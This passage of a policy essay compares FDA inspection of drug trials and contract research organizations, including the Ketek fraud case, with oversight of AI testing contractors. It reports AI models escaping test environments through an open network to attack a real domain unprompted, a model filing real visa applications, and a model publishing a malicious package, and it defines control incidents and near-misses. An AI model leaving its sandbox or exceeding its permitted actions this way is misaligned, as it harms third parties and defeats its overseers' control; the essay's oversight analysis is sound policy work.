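A pending federal rule would not fill the gap. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule was due in September but was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Once in force, it will require the organisation that suffers the attack to report it, which the organisation can't do if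 it hasn't noticed the attack.

General negligence law might help a little. Someone who creates a danger and later realises it usually must take reasonable care to prevent harm, which can include giving a warning. But the traditional rule concerns physical harm, and a court might not extend it to a copied database.

A contractor's clearest duty to report therefore comes from its contract. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends that contracts require vendors to notify customers of both incidents and vulnerabilities within a set time. An unintended open network is a vulnerability from the day it appears, even if no model has used it.

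A contract clause that requires the contractor to report incidents to its client informs only the client, which may prefer to keep them private. A contract research organization (CRO) that has taken on a drug sponsor's safety reporting must report to the FDA. The case for a similar duty to report to a public body is even stronger for an AI testing contractor, because it may be the only party that can see the same fault affecting several labs. If the lab also reports the incident, the public body can compare the two accounts.

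### The American agencies' key practices

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. Drug trial investigators must also report immediately, but a federal regulation imposes that duty.

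On 16 October, the day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten key practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The guidance is voluntary for labs and contractors.

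The agencies define a "control incident" much more broadly than the states define a "critical safety incident." The agencies' term covers significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits, including implied ones, and it doesn't require injury or deception. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding commands in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

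A control incident also differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its data, because the AI system itself causes the problem. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model left the practice environment without being instructed to, though it didn't break into any system.

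The Irregular break-ins probably qualify too. The labs clearly meant the attack to stay inside the simulation, and Irregular says the models went after the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". This weakens any argument that the models were only following a lab's instructions to attack a company. The agencies also list exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" as an example of a control incident, so the open network would not disqualify the break-ins.

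NSA (2026) describes the term more narrowly in its press release, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The full definition also covers incidents that affect no outside party. A lab that relied on the press release might fail to report an escape that an engineer stopped in time.

If someone finds an open network connection that no model has used, that would seem to count as a near-miss. Reporting near-misses goes further than the drug rules, which do not class a reaction as life-threatening just because a more severe form might have killed the patient. AI testing has good reason to be stricter, because an open connection may sit unused through thousands of runs before a model gets out through it. Reporting the connection when it is first found, before any harm is done, could prevent that.

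After an incident, the agencies want organisations to share information with affected parties, the government and the public. Labs should also set up a channel for outsiders to report problems to them. That would help a victim that knows which lab's model attacked it, but Hugging Face did not know at first. According to Hoefer, the document creates channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with the three government agencies.

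Unlike the state laws, the key practices cover organisations that evaluate AI agents as well as those that train them, so they apply to firms like Irregular. Later guidance may leave these firms out. A November bulletin from NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), sets out a plan to clarify the responsibilities of "model developers, deployers, and users". NIST should add testing contractors to that list.

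Labs and contractors may still hesitate to write candid reports. Hoefer warns that an account of what failed and what the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Section 312.32 partly addresses this worry. It states that a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and that the sponsor may deny that it is an admission. An AI reporting law could include the same provision. Victims could still use the facts in a report, as they should be able to, but a contractor could report an open network the day it found one, without first settling who was at fault.

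## Inspection by a regulator and the penalties behind it

A company that reports its own incident decides what goes into the report. The FDA can check what drug companies tell it because its inspectors may enter the premises of a sponsor or a contract research organization (CRO) and read the records. They do this under the Bioresearch Monitoring program, which the agency set up in 1977 to protect trial participants and verify the data companies submit.

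### What triggers an inspection

A sponsor can't stop the FDA from inspecting its contractors. Congress spelled out the agency's inspection authority in 2022, according to FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025), and the law covers establishments that sponsors use "in connection with developing an application". Those establishments must give the FDA access to their paper and electronic records, the computer systems that hold them, and the equipment that produced them.

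An estimated 77% of the FDA's clinical research inspections from fiscal 2012 to early 2023 supported the review of a company's application to sell a drug, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The others were routine checks, typically of ethics committees, or followed an allegation of wrongdoing. The FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 referrals a year, most of them reports that ethics committees must file.

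One application can name hundreds of clinical investigators. The FDA ranks them with a tool that weighs 23 signs of risk, such as high enrolment or an unusual number of deaths, and generally inspects three to five. It has no such tool for sponsors and CROs, so reviewers consider how complex the study is, who the patients are, when the company was last inspected, and whether anyone has complained. Sometimes they decide to visit the sponsor only after seeing what inspectors found at a hospital. Sponsors and CROs accounted for 8% of the inspections that GAO counted, and no law requires the FDA to visit any of them.

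The FDA usually gives notice before it inspects sponsors and contract research organizations. Its manual for these inspections, compliance program 7348.810, suggests at least five days, but the agency can arrive unannounced if a warning might affect what it finds. An AI testing contractor could easily close an open network in five days, so an inspector would also need logs from before the notice.

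### What inspectors ask about outsourced work

Under the manual, inspectors collect a list of every contractor and subcontractor, what each one does, and who at the sponsor chose and oversees it. They then ask for the written transfer of obligations and check whether the sponsor told the FDA about it, as the rules require. If the sponsor has handed over any duties, the inspector alerts the FDA centre that ordered the visit, which can send someone to inspect the CRO as well.

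Inspectors concentrate on the outsourced work that mattered most to the trial or that went wrong. They ask how the sponsor chose the CRO and whether the CRO met the sponsor's criteria. They check the CRO staff's qualifications and training, and read minutes and emails to see how often the two companies met and what they did about problems. When someone departed from a written procedure, inspectors trace who noticed, who reported it and whether anyone fixed the cause.

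Under the manual, however, inspectors on a routine visit confirm that the sponsor audited its CRO but don't ask to read the audit reports. The FDA adopted this policy because companies would write less candid reports if they expected a regulator to use them as evidence. The centre can still direct an inspector to obtain a report when there is a serious problem.

Similar questions would have been awkward for Anthropic and Irregular in spring 2026. An inspector would have asked for the document that made someone responsible for isolating the network. If the companies couldn't produce one, the inspector could have recorded that as a problem without knowing how the network worked.

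### From observations to penalties

When inspectors see what may be significant violations, they list them on a Form 483 and give it to the company's management at the end of the visit. The form is not a final judgement, and the company doesn't have to answer it. If the company replies within 15 business days, the FDA will generally consider the reply before deciding what to do. The agency advises companies to address each observation separately, say what they will fix and by when, and explain how they will check whether the fix worked.

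The inspector then recommends one of three classes for the inspection, and the FDA centre makes the final decision. The counts below come from FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, which covers inspections that the agency classified in the year to September 2024.

| Classification | What it means | Sponsors and CROs, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | Inspectors found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to justify further action | 83 |
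| Voluntary action indicated | Inspectors found problems, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them | 15 |
| Official action indicated | The violations seriously endangered participants, compromised their rights or made the data unreliable | 1 |

Official action often starts with a warning letter, which the FDA uses when a company could correct the violations with specific steps. The letter carries no fine, but the FDA can publish it and inspect again to see whether the company did what it promised.

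The FDA can also stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold. A sponsor generally has to wait 30 days after filing its plans before giving anyone an unapproved drug, and the agency can forbid the trial during that time. It can also impose a hold later, for instance if participants face an unreasonable risk. Once the trial is over, the FDA can refuse to approve the drug or reject some or all of the data, which may force the sponsor to repeat the work. In the worst cases, it can seize products, seek a court injunction or civil penalties, or refer people for prosecution. CROs that have accepted a sponsor's duties face these penalties too.

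### What the inspections find

The FDA classified 432 inspections of sponsors and CROs in the five fiscal years to 2024 and found that only four warranted official action. It doesn't publish separate figures for CROs in these metrics. Inspections of clinical investigators are far more common, with 609 in fiscal 2024, and 15 of those led to official action.

Inspectors most often found that sponsors and CROs had failed to monitor the trial properly and make sure it followed its plan. They also found failures to file the application a trial requires, and problems with safety reports. In a separate FDA tally for the same year, which also includes doctors who sponsor their own trials, 31 of 125 inspections ended with a Form 483. Some of these sponsors had written a monitoring plan but not followed it. Others had ended an investigator's participation for serious violations without telling the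 FDA, or had never properly tested the electronic systems that held their source records.

So the duty that sponsors most often outsource is also one of those that inspectors most often find neglected. The figures don't show whether outsourcing makes neglect more likely, because the FDA does not report which of these sponsors used a CRO.

### Ketek and the doctor with 407 patients

The best-documented case of a sponsor that hired out monitoring and ignored what it learned involves Ketek, an antibiotic for respiratory infections. Its maker, Aventis, ran study 3014 mainly to collect safety data, comparing Ketek with an established antibiotic. The trial enrolled more than 24,000 patients at over 1,800 sites in less than four months. Aventis hired a contract research organization, PPD, to monitor the sites.

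Anne Kirkman Campbell, who practised alone in rural Alabama and had never run an FDA-regulated study, enrolled 407 patients, compared with about 13 at an average site. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reports that Aventis paid her $400 per patient, which comes to about $163,000. None of her patients withdrew or lost touch, which is unusual in a group that large.

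The protocol had called for no more than 50 patients per site. In December 2001 Aventis let sites enrol up to 500 without adequately strengthening the monitoring. PPD's monitors visited Kirkman Campbell in November, when she had enrolled 65 patients. They did not return until February 2002, when she had enrolled all 407 and they could only report bad enrolments because it was too late to prevent them.

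The FDA's *Warning Letter* of October 2007 to Sanofi-Aventis, the company that Aventis had become, describes many warning signs at Kirkman Campbell's trial site. On many days she had assigned 10 to 15 or more patients to a treatment within seconds or a minute of one another, often while her office was closed for lunch. One patient's signature on a consent form looked like the study coordinator's handwriting. The site had reported no side effects for the first 360 patients. PPD told Aventis that the laboratory results were "so uniform as to potentially be the same sample".

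PPD asked for a conference call, which was held on 4 March 2002. By then PPD and Aventis had checked the data against source records for only 49 of the 407 patients, though the monitoring plan required a quarter of them, or about 102.

### What Aventis did with the warnings

Aventis agreed to investigate, but its checks were unlikely to expose a fraud. A company statistician tried to calculate how likely the matching laboratory results were to arise by chance, but gave up because it was unclear what counted as a match. The statistician then compared how much results varied at Kirkman Campbell's site in Alabama and at the two other sites with the most patients. One of those, site 096, also had suspiciously consistent results, so the statistician concluded that a systematic pattern at the Alabama site was unlikely.

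The FDA objected that site 096 might have had the same problem. PPD had compared the Alabama site with nine others and also noticed that it resembled site 096, but the agency found no evidence that Aventis looked into the resemblance. A lab could easily make the same mistake. If it had judged the network traffic in one of Irregular's tests by comparing it with other runs in the same environment, the traffic might have looked normal, because the connection was open in all of them.

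The statistician also checked for forged birth dates. People who invent dates tend to overuse certain final digits, and the statistician found no such pattern. But Kirkman Campbell could have copied the details of real patients who had never joined the study, and their birth dates would have looked natural.

Most of the other follow-up was paperwork. Aventis and PPD generated more than 125 memos to file, which recorded violations after patients had finished the study. An Aventis manager told the FDA that the memos were meant to train the investigator, but conceded that training her at that stage had little value. Kirkman Campbell ignored most of the letters, faxes and emails that asked for explanations. In July 2002 PPD stopped trying to resolve the remaining problems, and Aventis submitted the study to the FDA the same month.

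FDA inspectors visited her that October for a routine check of the data. She later pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud over a patient who did not exist. According to a notice from the FDA, a court sentenced her in March 2004 to 57 months in prison, fined her about $557,000 and ordered her to pay Aventis about $926,000 in restitution.

Ann Marie Cisneros, who had monitored the site for PPD, disputed that Aventis was a victim. "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it," she said of the fraud. Aventis answered that it learned of the fraud only after submitting the study, and after criminal investigators had used methods that may not be available to a sponsor. In its letter, the FDA took a position between these two. It accused Aventis of knowing about "pervasive problems" at the site and failing to investigate allegations of fraud adequately, a serious charge even if nobody at the company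 was certain that the patients were invented.

### What the case says about hiring out monitoring

PPD's visits did not fulfill Aventis's duty. Under the drug regulations, a sponsor that learns an investigator is breaking the rules must promptly either make the investigator comply or end the investigator's part in the trial and notify the FDA. The agency found no evidence that Aventis had done either. It acknowledged the contract with PPD but wrote that Aventis "retains responsibility for ensuring proper monitoring".

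That sentence is weaker evidence than it looks on whether a sponsor can transfer its responsibility under section 312.52. The letter doesn't discuss what Aventis had transferred in writing. Aventis had also audited the site itself and joined some of PPD's visits, so it could hardly have argued that monitoring was entirely PPD's responsibility. A case in which the sponsor had clearly transferred its obligations in writing and stayed out of the monitoring would test the legal question better, though the FDA would probably be just as displeased.

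The case shows that a contractor can detect much of the problem and still fail to prevent harm. PPD's staff on the site saw that the numbers made no sense, but they reported to a client that had ordered a very large, fast study and needed the results for its application. If a lab ignored an AI testing contractor's warnings, the contractor would have no regulator to call.

Kirkman Campbell was not the only problem. The FDA inspected eight sites in study 3014 to check the data and considered four of them unreliable. Another doctor had no written consent from 30 patients, and after Aventis asked PPD to have them sign late, PPD found that several forms were backdated. Although checking a medical licence takes only a few minutes, one of the highest-enrolling investigators was on probation with California's medical board for gross negligence when Aventis chose him.

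### How the FDA handled Ketek

The FDA also handled the case poorly. In January 2003 it presented study 3014 to its outside advisers without telling them that the data might be unreliable. It approved Ketek in April 2004, about a year and a half after its inspectors had found signs of fraud.

FDA officials later said that they had not relied on the study and had reviewed it only for safety findings that would count against the drug. They said they had kept the doubts about it from the advisers to avoid compromising a criminal investigation, according to Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. This defence is partly reasonable, since a bad study can still reveal a danger. But a study whose investigators fail to record side effects is likely to make a drug look safe, and advisers who don't know about that failure can't discount the results. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, also alleged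 that managers had pressed reviewers to change their conclusions, which the officials did not address in their reply.

A Sanofi-Aventis spokeswoman defended the company by noting that the FDA had not relied on the Ketek study, and said the company had conducted it in good faith, according to FDAnews' *FDA Criticizes Sanofi-Aventis for Failing to Act on Ketek Trial*.

The penalties came slowly. According to a later FDA letter, the agency started proceedings to disqualify Kirkman Campbell from research in May 2006. That was more than two years after her sentencing. The FDA sent its warning letter to the sponsor five years after the inspection. By then Ketek had been on sale for over three years, and the FDA had withdrawn its approval for two of the drug's three uses because the risks outweighed the benefits.

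### Too few inspectors

Ketek is an old case, but GAO has also criticized the coverage and speed of FDA inspections more recently. The number of clinical research inspections for drugs peaked in fiscal 2017 and had fallen by nearly half when GAO reported in 2024. The pandemic explains part of the drop. The FDA also had only about 100 investigators for this work, and many left because of low pay and constant travel. New recruits can take a year to be ready to inspect alone. From fiscal 2018 to July 2023, the agency failed to finish about 30% of one common type of inspection in the time requested.

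Inspection numbers have since recovered. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports around 650 inspections in fiscal 2021 and over 1,000 in fiscal 2024 across the whole program, which covers more than drugs.

Inspections are also concentrated in the United States. In recent applications with usable data, about two thirds of clinical investigators worked elsewhere, but 72% of the inspections GAO counted were domestic. The FDA says American data are often more relevant to American patients and that domestic visits use its staff more efficiently. Both claims are probably true, but a sponsor could conclude that a careless trial is less likely to be inspected if it is run abroad.

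The low rate of serious findings is hard to interpret. *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance* (Hayes, 2025) describes a study by FDA officials of 2,386 trial inspections from 2017 to 2023, of which 0.3%, or about seven, required official action. The officials see improving compliance. But investigators told GAO they were frustrated that the problems they found did not lead to more serious classifications, which suggests that the low rate partly reflects how the FDA grades its findings.

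The regulations for studies used to seek approval for generic drugs, the kind that Cetero and Synapse ran, don't include basic requirements such as following the protocol and keeping records. An inspector who finds a laboratory ignoring its protocol may have no rule to cite. The FDA has begun revising these regulations. Any future inspector of AI tests would have the same problem on a larger scale, since no binding rule yet requires a contractor to isolate a network.

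### Nobody can inspect an AI testing contractor

No regulator has comparable powers over a firm like Irregular. The British and American AI institutes, AISI and CAISI, examine models by agreement with the labs. A prosecutor could seize a contractor's logs with a warrant, but would need grounds to suspect a crime and would usually act after the damage had been done.

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest equivalent in AI to a drug regulator that inspects trials. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

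All of these powers apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A firm that only tests other companies' models is not a provider, and the Act's enforcement rules for these models don't authorise the Commission to enter its offices or suspend its tests. The AI Office would have to ask each of Irregular's clients how Irregular had set up a network, and the clients might not know.

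The FDA had to worry about a similar gap until Congress clarified its powers in 2022. Congress's wording covers any establishment a sponsor uses to develop an application, and it would be easy to adapt into a rule about outside firms that a lab uses to test a model.

### Investigations and audits by consent

For now, labs invite outsiders to investigate them. For an investigation at OpenAI, METR's staff spent six days on site and took no payment. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend.

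METR has some advantages over a government inspector. It understands the models better than most agencies do, and it can check a transcript for signs that a model was rationalising its behaviour, which FDA inspectors have never had to do. It also has less reason than a paid auditor to please the labs.

An outside investigator can go only where the lab lets it. If the lab refuses, the investigator can only complain in public, whereas an FDA inspector can cite a federal law. A lab's consent also doesn't bind its contractor, so Irregular wouldn't have to answer METR's questions just because Anthropic had agreed to. And a lab can't arrange an investigation of an incident it hasn't noticed. This is why routine FDA inspections matter. They don't require an invitation, and the inspectors who went to Alabama had none from Aventis.

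*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more permanent arrangement in which outside auditors regularly check labs' safety and security claims and compare the labs' practices with relevant standards. The auditors would see confidential information under secure conditions. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. The levels range from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

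The levels address a weakness of the phrase "third-party tested". A favourable report can follow either six days at a lab or a year of continuous access, and at present an outsider can't easily tell which. A scale would also have been useful in drug trials. Chemists at the laboratory Cetero hid failed runs, so its clients needed an audit designed to withstand deception, but they seem to have had an ordinary one.

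The proposal is about auditing labs and would affect contractors only indirectly. If a lab claimed to run all its hazardous tests in isolation, an auditor would have to inspect the contractor's network to verify the claim. Whether the contractor allowed this would depend on its contract with the lab. A lab could also avoid the inspection by making no such claim, unless a standard or a law required one.

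### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

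The three bills differ in how far the regulator could go. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have the power to stop a model but no detailed rules for running a test. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is the closest of the three to what the FDA does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

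These main provisions target developers, so none would clearly give the regulator power to inspect a testing contractor. Each could still affect contractors through their clients. Under the MONITOR Act, a lab seeking approval would presumably submit test results, and the regulator would have reason to ask who produced them and how. An evaluator stationed inside Anthropic under the SAFE AI Act could have read the transcripts of the company's outside tests, and might have noticed that models kept reaching the internet. That evaluator would not have seen Irregular's work for Google unless an evaluator at Google shared information about it.

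The liability provision would probably do the most for victims of an escaped test, because they could claim damages from the lab even if the contractor had left the network open. This would also give the lab a strong financial reason to check the contractor's work.

### Whether inspection works without the power to approve

The usual objection to copying the FDA is that its inspectors are effective only because the agency decides which drugs companies may sell. Companies don't have to reply to a Form 483, but one with a valuable application pending has a strong reason to. If the FDA rejects a CRO's data, the CRO's clients may have to repeat their studies, and they will be careful about hiring it again. An AI lab can release its model even if its contractor's test was worthless. Irregular, a testing contractor, says it has lost no clients.

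The FDA's inspections are closely tied to its approval decisions. When the agency is short of staff, it puts inspections for pending applications first, because it has promised the industry decisions by certain dates. It postpones routine checks of ethics committees, which sell nothing and have no applications pending. An agency that inspected AI contractors might postpone its visits in the same way if no decision depended on the results.

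But approval is a poor tool for preventing harm from hazardous AI tests. Most FDA inspections of clinical research examine completed studies, which is soon enough to protect future patients from a drug that doesn't work. Mythos 5 would already have published its malicious package during testing by the time a lab applied to release it. The clinical hold is more relevant because it lets the FDA stop a trial that endangers people, whether or not the drug would eventually win approval.

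A hold does depend on a kind of permission, because a sponsor cannot legally start giving people an unapproved drug until it has filed its plans and waited. The objection is right to that extent, so an AI regulator would need a law that let it forbid or suspend hazardous tests. Congress could pass such a law without creating a system for approving models. The law would cover far fewer activities than an approval system, and the regulator would only have to judge whether a test environment was closed, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe to release.

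Several of the FDA's other sanctions don't depend on approval. Kirkman Campbell went to prison for mail fraud, which is unrelated to drug regulation. Fines and injunctions also work against companies that sell no regulated product. Inspectors could enter Kirkman Campbell's clinic and compare the forms with the charts, and that made the difference in her case. An agency with a right of entry and a modest power to fine could have tried to load a public website from one of Irregular's test machines.

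The Ketek case is also a reason not to expect too much from approval. The FDA had the power to refuse the drug, knew that part of its largest safety study was fraudulent, and approved it on other evidence. Aventis faced no evident consequences for how it had handled PPD's warnings until it received a letter three and a half years later. The agency was also under pressure to decide on the application, as an AI regulator would be when a developer was waiting to release a model.

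The objection is strongest against a regulator that can only visit and write reports, which would be in roughly METR's position but with a better right of entry. Even that regulator would have been useful in the first half of 2026, because the labs and Irregular did not want to leave the network open and would almost certainly have closed it as soon as someone told them. But if a contractor knew about a fault and preferred to keep testing, an inspector would need the power to stop the test.
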